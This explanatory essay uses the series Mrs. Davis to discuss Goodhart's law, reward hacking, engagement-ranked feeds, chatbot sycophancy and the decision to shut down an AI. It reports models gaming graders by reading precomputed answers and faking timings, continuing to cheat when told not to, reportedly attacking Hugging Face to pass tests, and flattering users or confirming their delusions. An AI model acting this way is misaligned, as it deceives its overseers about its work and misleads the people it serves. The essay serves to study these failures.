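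The harm from optimizing a flawed measure depends on how extreme its errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A restaurant guide that ranks places by their online ratings could suffer from either. If a few restaurants buy thousands of fake reviews, they will fill the top of the list, and a high rank will be a poor guide to the food. If the restaurants that spend the most on reviews also spend the least on ingredients, those at the top will serve worse food than those in the middle.

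In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced the harmful kind of failure. They trained a small language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Its reward rose steadily, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%.

Most of that fall came from questions the model didn't answer. Before training, 90% of its responses included an answer in the required form, and afterwards only 10.9% did. The model was supposed to put its answer at the end, but it learned to write so much lawyerly prose that it usually reached the length limit first. The researchers named this after Saul Goodman, the lawyer in the television series *Better Call Saul*. They don't yet know whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself.

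The reward included nothing for being right, so it is unsurprising that the model didn't become a better lawyer. It also left questions unanswered, though nobody had rewarded it for that. This was a side effect of rewarding length, which presumably looked harmless.

### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about measures that include only some of what people value. Their model has these parts:

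- s = (s₁, …, s_L) is a state of the world, described by the amounts of the L things people care about.
- U(s) is how good that state is for people. It goes up whenever any one of the amounts goes up.
- C(s) ≤ 0 is the condition that a state must meet to be possible. C also goes up with every amount, so having more of anything uses up room that something else could have had.
- Ũ is the measure the machine maximises. It depends on only J of the L things, where J is smaller than L.
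- b_k is the lowest that the amount of thing k can go.

Their first theorem is that if the machine's work settles at a final state s\*, then s\*_k = b_k for every k that the measure omits, which means that everything the designers left out ends up as low as it can go. To prove this, suppose that some omitted thing were still above its minimum. The machine could then reduce it a little, use the room this frees to increase something that counts, and get a higher score, so s\* would not be the final state.

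This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be bearable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it will be a disaster. For any level u, however bad, maximising the measure will eventually bring U(s) down to u or below, whichever things the designers chose to count, provided the minimum for an omitted thing is low enough. This holds if and only if the set of states where C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The condition is met, for example, when benefits and costs are additive and each extra unit of a thing brings less and less benefit for a cost that never disappears.

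"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that chooses posts for users. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. But if the system counts only revenue and engagement quality, it does best by raising each to about 7.1 and letting variety and well-being fall to zero. This raises its own score from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the real total from 20 to 14.1.

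Something like this happens to the convent in *Mrs. Davis*. It doesn't appear in a measure of customer satisfaction, and the algorithm gives it up for something it does value. But the theorem fits the rest of the show badly. If the algorithm had spent ten years maximizing a narrow measure, most of what the measure left out should be in ruins by 2023. Instead, its users credit it with ending famine and war. Perhaps hungry customers are hard to satisfy, so the measure leaves out less than it seems to. The theorem also assumes that everything competes for the same limited resources, when in practice one good thing often brings others with it.

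The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by revising it at regular intervals, so that it always includes what matters most at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The machine could also leave everything unmeasured as it found it, but that is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of those things. Joy's program had neither safeguard. It kept the same first rule for ten years, and no company was in charge of revising it.

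*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar argument about ability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an incomplete measure of what its designers want causes a catastrophe unless they can supply an astronomical amount of information about those wants. An agent with limited enough abilities can still improve on the present with such a measure, a result called Goldilocks' law. The line about the Holy Grail would probably have done no harm in a loyalty app for one restaurant chain.

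### Would a real AI misread the rule?

A current language model wouldn't make the algorithm's first mistake. These models learn from huge amounts of text, in which people call things like room-temperature superconductors a holy grail, and they readily explain that the manual's line describes an ideal. The algorithm is out of date in this respect, as DeepMind's "Paperclip Paradox" would predict. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, which may not be what the designers intended.

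METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported a clear case of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks, one of which was to write a fast piece of code. The code o3 wrote instead found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

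How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring program, which probably made cheating easier and may also have suggested the idea.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried five versions of the instructions for one task, with 20 runs of each, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The figure was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when METR asked o3 to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was 70% when the instructions said that the code would help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease. Each run accounts for five percentage points, so these differences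 may be due to chance. But o3 planned to cheat in most runs of every version.

METR admits that models may treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. People who did the same tasks could have thought so too, and were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated this way.

A later experiment, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether a model follows people's wishes or the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during training. They made two copies of a version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and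 the leaders prefer finishing the task. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies faced the same promise, so a failure to understand it can't explain the difference. The copies differed in their beliefs about who wanted what, and the later version sided much more strongly with the grader. Both versions came from a part of training that aimed only at ability and included no safety training, and neither was the o3 that the public used.

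Other evidence also points to training by reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through problems. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI tests fail, cites an even larger difference from another benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about one family of models.

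Some of the cases from 2026 are as elaborate as the Grail quest. Rogero reports that in July, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. This is fairly similar to Mrs. Davis sending a nun into a whale to improve customer satisfaction, though the models at least went after something that could have helped their scores.

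Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about advanced AI, but he cites evidence on both sides. Some of the studies found that more capable models cheat more often, others found exceptions, and one found the opposite.

The most reassuring results come from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026), which gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, then checked all 2,912 attempts for cheating and found it in 38 (1.3%). None of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code. The tasks differ too much from METR's to compare rates directly, but isolating the grader clearly helped. Models still sometimes tried to cheat, and one of Google's, Gemini 4 Argon, did so in 5.3% of its attempts.

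Cole and colleagues also found a milder problem that involved no cheating. The models could test their work on some example cases, but their final scores came from hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the models scored an average of 18 percentage points lower on the hidden cases. Some of that gap is expected, because certain tasks deliberately tested new conditions. The rest looks like Goodhart's law, since the models' work suited the examples better than the task itself.

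### A purpose left over from another use

Joy wrote her program for a restaurant, and it kept following the restaurant's first rule after she released the code to everyone. Popsugar draws a lesson about AI from this, saying the series shows the consequences of handing control to "an algorithm that may be operating based on biases we don't understand."

OpenAI had a similar problem with goblins. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures when training the one called "Nerdy". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then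 spread to responses that didn't use the personality. According to Rogero, this happened because OpenAI trained newer models on some of what earlier models had written, and the newer models picked up the habit.

OpenAI turned the personality off in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. It could do so because it still controlled the models and their training, whereas nobody controls Joy's program. But Joy's problem was easier to fix in another way, because her leftover rule was written in the code, where anyone who read it could have found and deleted it. The liking for goblins wasn't written down anywhere, so OpenAI had to work out where it came from.

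Reward hacking can also continue after the reward is gone. METR points out that a model gains nothing from a high score on METR's tests, because the scores aren't used in its training. Its cheating is probably left over from earlier training that rewarded it. Similarly, the algorithm's users still earn wings ten years after the restaurant rejected the app.

The same thing may explain part of what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found. The reinforcement learning in their four pairs of models used mathematics and programming problems, but afterwards the models gamed tasks that involved no programming 43% more often on average. The increase on programming tasks was 301%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Most of the eight models have open weights, so anyone can download one of those and use it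 to answer customers' complaints, whatever its makers trained it to do.

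## Do real systems built to please people behave like Mrs. Davis?

The rule in the algorithm's code is to satisfy customers. This differs from keeping them coming back, and neither necessarily makes anyone better off. A system built to please people could try to increase any of four things. Engagement is what people do, such as clicking, replying or watching to the end. A satisfaction rating is what they say about an experience soon after it. What they want on reflection is what they would choose with time to think. Their welfare is how well their lives go, whatever they click or say.

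Lindelof imagines a viewer who has been on YouTube for seven hours. That is very high engagement, and the viewer may have given every video a thumbs-up. The next morning, the same person might say that two hours would have been plenty. Even so, the other five may have done no harm, for example if the viewer was stuck in bed with a broken leg.

Mrs. Davis officially aims to satisfy its users, and even asks Simone for a rating before it shuts down. Critics such as Merchant mostly discuss it as an app that competes for attention. Its behaviour doesn't fully fit either description. The lie to Celeste satisfied her but made her life worse. Wiley's false death sentence did nearly the opposite, and a program that asked him for a rating every hour would have called it off. The algorithm seems to pursue welfare at some times and ratings at others, depending on what suits the plot.

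Real systems need a measurable target. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they have a strong reason to choose engagement. Chatbot companies have often used ratings. Researchers have studied the results of these choices, though not in connection with *Mrs. Davis*.

### How a feed decides what comes first

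For each post, a feed's software predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that sets how much that response counts, then adds up the results. The post with the highest total goes first.

The invented example below has only three posts and three possible responses, which are liking, replying to or hiding a post. A like always counts 1. The last three columns give each post's score under different weights for replying and hiding.

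| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding it | Reply 10, hide 0 | Reply 1, hide 0 | Reply 10, hide −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Political insult | 10% | 8% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Guide to mending a bicycle | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

When a reply counts as much as ten likes, the insult ranks first by a wide margin because people argue with it. It ranks last under the other two settings. The user and the posts are the same in all three cases, so the company has changed what this person sees just by editing a number.

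The bicycle guide can't rank first under any weights that count likes in a post's favour, because the dog post scores higher on likes and equally well on everything else. If this user has a broken bicycle, the guide may be the most useful of the three, but the table doesn't record that.

X, formerly Twitter, similarly says that its "For You" feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted responses. According to Slashdot, it also published the weights in 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code, reports a weight of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing. By these weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. The analysis warns against treating this as an exchange rate for real behaviour, and the system makes five further adjustments before the feed is final.

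Companies change these weights often. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* praised it for apparently giving no credit when a user merely paused over a tweet while scrolling. People pause over trashy posts they would never share, much as drivers slow down to look at an accident. The newer code does give credit for the time a user spends on a post.

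### What people clicked and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ordinary feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

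The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the ordinary feed expressed more anger than about 68% of tweets in the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Ordinary feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
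| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanted tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Readers wanted tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

People liked the ordinary feed's choices very slightly better overall, but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that this feed made people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, then, the feed that kept people on the site longer was not the one whose choices they said they preferred.

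The researchers had expected the ordinary feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to return. Readers did feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A feed of this kind seems to raise strong feelings of every sort, whereas the algorithm in *Mrs. Davis* tries to soothe people.

Milli and colleagues then tried an obvious remedy. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so that person had judged. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan. But the selection was less partisan mostly because it left out tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

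Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. A real feed would also have many more than twenty tweets to choose from, perhaps including some polite ones from political opponents. And people were judging whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they had just read. Those answers are more reflective than clicks, but much less reflective than what people would say after a month of thinking about how to spend their evenings.

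### Do feeds change people as well as their screens?

A tweet that makes someone think worse of their opponents for a minute may have no lasting effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

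A later experiment on X suggests one reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to keep their feed set to either ranked or newest-first for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes, as in the Meta study. Turning it on for people who had been using the newest-first feed moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Among these people, 42.5% of their priorities matched those that Republicans consider important, compared with 37.8% for people who stayed with the newest-first feed. Neither change affected how much people disliked the opposing party or how satisfied they were with life.

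The ranked feed also led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. That would explain why switching off the ranking changes so little. Alternatively, the two groups may have differed from the start. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed, and people who choose to avoid a ranking may respond to it differently from others.

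Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could write the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users around the 2024 election. Compared with showing the newest posts first, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share any differently. A third feed reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific posters. It cut the outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

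The longest of these experiments produced some of the smallest effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. It tested five new feeds, most of them meant to reduce political hostility. One moved insults down and constructive posts up, and another added reliable news. Together, the five feeds reduced an index of polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

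The same experiment also measured several outcomes a feed might be designed to raise. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't detectably change. The verdict on the new feeds therefore depends on whether they are judged by time spent, satisfaction or well-being. Stray and colleagues think the benefits would grow if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to it. The researchers also couldn't alter what participants saw on their phones.

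These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds control their users. Over a few weeks or months, a feed can greatly change what people see, sometimes change what they think, and barely change what they do. But the participants had all lived for years among people who use ranked feeds, and an experiment on a small share of users can't show what everyone would be like if the feeds had never existed. Even so, the measured effects are far weaker than the influence shown in the series, where people blow up a truckload of jam.

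### How approval teaches a chatbot to flatter

A chatbot has more opportunity than a feed to say exactly what each person wants to hear, because it writes something new for each of them, while a feed can only choose from what other people have written. AI researchers call telling people what they want to hear "sycophancy."

This behaviour can arise without anybody wanting it. Companies collect people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, for example by having them choose the better of two. They use these judgements to train a preference model, a second program that predicts which answers people will like. The chatbot then answers many requests, and training makes it more likely to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

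Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poor business plan, and it can either praise the plan or point out that the costs exceed the income. If 55 out of 100 people prefer the praise, and nothing else in the training pushes the other way, praise gets the higher score every time the question comes up. The chatbot could then end up flattering almost everybody, rather than about half. Training can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a strong habit, which is one way Goodhart's law can work.

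Companies usually offset the pressure to please by also rewarding accuracy and other qualities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company got the balance wrong in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The model was one of those behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

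OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic tests generally looked good, but the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model didn't measure sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model as a "human sanity check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

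OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It called the release "the wrong call" and said that in future it would hold back a model over personality or honesty problems, even when its test results looked good. In an earlier statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

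The viewer on MetaFilter who wanted people to sanity-check the algorithm's decisions might find this discouraging. OpenAI had people doing that, and they noticed the fault, but the company overruled them because customers liked the update. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the update, so a test that relied partly on the same ratings was unlikely to reveal the fault.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to have released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", which is close to the definition of misalignment. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models had a section against sycophancy. Unlike Joy's program, this model had an owner, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

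### Advice from something that takes your side

The GPT-4o update was an unusually bad case, but milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies on 11,587 personal questions and statements. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

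Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 cases in which the forum had decided that the writer was wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. Because every case had gone against the writer, the models could disagree with the forum only by siding with the writer, and a Reddit vote doesn't settle who was morally wrong. But the researchers found similar results with other judges, and the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, some involving lies or forgery.

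They then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI, half with a version that took their side and half with one that didn't. Afterwards, those with the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read the critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering ones.

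People still preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to come back. Some called it "objective" or "honest". People trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI, but the answer influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one. They didn't include a neutral version because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the critical AI persuading people to apologise, rather than the flattering one discouraging them. The participants were also all American, and they reported what they intended to do, which isn't always what people do.

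Celeste would have fitted well into this study, since the algorithm took her side against her daughter and she kept trusting it. But the algorithm lied to her knowingly, whereas a chatbot that calls someone's behaviour reasonable may not be hiding a better answer.

### Scripts, masters and chosen ones

Experiments last for minutes, so we can't learn much from them about people who consult a chatbot all day. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, sorted them and summarised the patterns.

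They looked for conversations that might disempower a user, meaning that the user might end up with false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe and moderate cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software.

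Some of the examples could have come from *Mrs. Davis*. People asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating and got exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait three or four hours before sending". They sent the messages, often unchanged, and came back for the next line. They were rather like the proxies in the series, except that the person at the other end didn't know the words came from Claude. Some regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others addressed Claude as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, and one pattern of heavy dependence included the question "should I shower or eat first".

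Some Claude users also believed that they were prophets or chosen ones, and in some conversations Claude answered with "CONFIRMED". In the series, the algorithm starts this kind of story and the user goes along with it. In these conversations, the users usually brought the belief themselves, looked for agreement and built on the agreement they got. A company can tell its chatbot not to invent quests, but it's harder to stop the chatbot from being agreeable about a quest that the user is already on.

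Users gave these conversations more thumbs-ups than average. Approval was well below average when people had visibly acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but still above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about an embarrassing text message but miss a user's belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

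Sharma and colleagues checked whether a preference model would make the problem worse. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests that invited it to take over the user's judgement, then used a preference model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best ones. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so training Claude with this preference model wouldn't have taught it to dominate people or to stop doing so.

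In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. The models had changed, but the mix of people giving ratings, or how much they were willing to confide, may have changed too. The study also covered only Claude, examined each conversation in isolation, and mostly measured the potential for harm. It found clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%, though people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

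### Who runs the errands?

A chatbot that can only write leaves the user to act on its answers, but a personal agent can act for the user. It can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched a personal agent called Dots in 2026, and Meta launched one called Muse.

These agents do tasks themselves, whereas the algorithm in *Mrs. Davis* gets people to do them. To find the widower's piano, it has other people haul every possible match into a field. An agent with the same request would presumably search the listings, write to the sellers and ask its user before paying. The person who owns the accounts can also disconnect the agent.

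The reversal is incomplete because somebody still has to deliver the piano, and that person may be following a machine's plan for a customer they never meet. If many people's agents dealt with the same sellers and couriers, those workers could spend much of their day running errands for software, though they would earn wages rather than wings.

An agent could also be sycophantic by acting for a user, not only by agreeing with them. If a chatbot agrees too readily with an angry customer and writes an angry message, the customer still has to send it, but an agent with access to the customer's email could send it itself. This is a guess, since studies of sycophancy have mostly concerned conversation. But approval would be an even poorer guide for agents, because people would tend to rate a task when it was finished, before its effects had reached anyone else.

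### Many systems and not much obedience

Lindelof himself pointed out the biggest difference between Mrs. Davis and real systems. Bullard reports that he said at SXSW that people imagine a single HAL, Skynet or Mrs. Davis, but there will be "hundreds of millions of different algorithms". One might sound like a kindergarten teacher and another like a drill sergeant, depending on what gets a person through the day.

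So far he has been right that there is more than one system. The feed experiments alone involved Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X and Bluesky, and the 11 models in the sycophancy study came from competing companies. People can leave one without giving up the others. In the series, refusing the algorithm means joining a convent or a resistance movement, and the algorithm turns out to have been using the resistance's servers.

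Real systems also have much less power over their users. None can send millions of people to a field or offer a status symbol that people would agree to die for. When Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on a particular feed, about 15% admitted afterwards that they hadn't stuck to it most of the time. People often ignore recommendations, and they use chatbots mainly for tasks they choose themselves. About 40% of the conversations in the Claude study were about software.

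Competition doesn't necessarily make these systems better for people, however. Cheng and colleagues expect market forces to do little about sycophancy, because companies have few reasons to remove something users prefer. A chatbot that tells people to apologise may be better for them but still lose them to one that doesn't. The algorithm in *Mrs. Davis* has no rivals, so it could have told Celeste the truth without losing users to a competitor.

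## Is Simone right to switch it off?

By the time Simone can have the algorithm shut down, she has stopped hating it. She had to, because she can destroy the Grail only by drinking from it unselfishly, and Connolly points out that hating the algorithm would have been a selfish reason to drink. According to High On Films, in their last conversation she forgives its part in her father's death and accepts that it never meant to harm anyone, but she still asks it to shut down.

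Hernandez was "incredibly terrified" of this scene, according to Looper's *Mrs. Davis' Creators Were 'Terrified' Of This Simone & Celeste Scene*, and the crew filmed it twice. She wanted the decision to feel difficult. Gilpin thought what Simone learns from Joy makes the decision harder. In Looper's *Mrs. Davis S1 Finale*, Gilpin says Simone expected to defeat an evil, soulless mother and instead found "a little robot kid that just wants to please its mom".

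### Made to satisfy

The algorithm argues that it has made people feel better and given them a sense of purpose. Simone agrees, but replies, "You weren't made to care, you were made to satisfy," as quoted by Digital Trends. Speaking through Celeste, the algorithm suggests that every mother's purpose is to protect her children from pain. Simone says that nobody can avoid pain and that the algorithm's job is to help people when they feel it, according to Den of Geek.

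Her second reason is that she wants a world where people don't depend on an algorithm to tell them what to do or how to live. This is separate from the first reason, because an algorithm could care about its users and still make them helpless. People can also use a tool that doesn't care about them, such as a dictionary, without becoming dependent on it.

Vulture's essay *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* treats the line about caring as the thesis of the series. It argues that caring is harder and messier than satisfying a customer but is the only way to make the world better, and that satisfaction lasts only until the customer wants something else. It admits that the two can look the same to the customer, who gets what they wanted either way.

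The widower with the lost piano is a difficult case for this argument. Reactor points out that filling a field with pianos let him feel cared for and finish the search himself. He didn't mind that Simone had forgotten to pray for him, because he had his piano. If care is only a feeling in the helper, it is hard to see what he missed.

Lindelof would probably have taken the piano too. In The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic*, he says he would use a good therapy bot at $25 an hour if that was what he could afford and it made him feel better. He also says that early in the pandemic, an algorithm with all the data could have told people not to bother disinfecting their groceries, without considering that the ritual made frightened people feel safe. Simone's complaint is nearly the opposite, since Mrs. Davis would have noticed the fear and might well have encouraged the cleaning.

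### What would a system that cared do differently?

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) asks how closely AI alignment methods approximate care. He doesn't discuss *Mrs. Davis*, but his answer helps make Simone's distinction concrete.

Christian describes three methods. In reinforcement learning, the designer and the machine are like a manager and a subordinate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour and adopts it. A robot that sees someone reach for a cup should hand it over, though its programmers have to make sure it doesn't learn to get coffee for itself. The third method, used by chatbot companies, is to train the machine on people's judgements, and Christian compares the result to whatever a focus group would approve of most.

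Christian says that taking on another person's goals is part of care but isn't enough. A machine that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from their behaviour would help them gamble. He draws further requirements from two old stories about machines that look after people. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small rooms where a Machine meets their needs, and it destroys any baby who looks too strong to be happy there. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automatic house ties the children's shoes and builds whatever world they imagine, including one with lions feeding.

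Christian concludes from these that a carer must accept people as they are, but sometimes refuse what they ask for. It must also help them look after each other and, where possible, stop needing care.

Mrs. Davis does better than Forster's Machine at getting people to help each other, since that was the purpose of Joy's app. But it does this by rewarding them with wings, and Christian is wary of rewards as a basis for care. He describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, until Gans found her force-feeding the boy water. Christian says parents use rewards for short-term purposes, within a relationship that doesn't depend on them. The user who blows up the convent's jam for wings seems to have no other relationship with the nuns.

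The algorithm's worst failure is that it keeps its users dependent on it. It keeps wings scarce, so most users are always working towards them, and when it shuts down, users stare at blank phones. It also fails to refuse Celeste. A system that cared about her could have told her the truth about Simone or declined to answer.

With Wiley, though, the algorithm behaves much more like a carer. He wanted wings, and it put him through the roller coaster, which he would never have asked for. Christian lists several grounds on which a carer might override a person's wishes, including what the person's future self would want and what is objectively good for them. Wiley is glad afterwards, so both grounds arguably justify the roller coaster. Simone is right about what Joy's code was made to do, but the algorithm may have been doing something different ten years later.

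### The case for leaving it on

The strongest objection to the shutdown is that it could lead to war and famine. The algorithm's users credit it with ending both, and the story never shows whether they are right. If they are even partly right, its instructions may be moving grain and keeping soldiers at home, and nobody knows whether people could take over that work by the next morning. Avoiding one famine would be worth a few more years of dependence. The closing montage covers only the first minutes after the shutdown, so it can't show whether war or famine followed.

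Simone has no plan for what comes next, and the algorithm says goodbye to everybody and stops. Even someone who agreed with everything she says to it could have asked for a year's notice to train people and hand over the important jobs.

The algorithm has also helped people. Wiley went to the pyramid feeling worthless and came out wanting to live. Mother Superior believes in the algorithm's benevolence and asks Simone one last time to consider its fate. She argues for it without knowing about the chicken wings, the most embarrassing fact about it, because Simone won't spoil her happiness by telling her, according to Vulture's essay. Simone's silence is kind, but it has something in common with the algorithm's lie to Celeste.

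The Cinemaholic says that users are heartbroken when the algorithm is gone, because it was to them what Jesus was to Simone, and that Simone believes they will learn to live without it, as she will have to live without Jay. But Simone chose to give up Jay, for his sake, while the users had no choice about losing the algorithm. The synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes describes her as fighting to free "a society that may not want to be freed".

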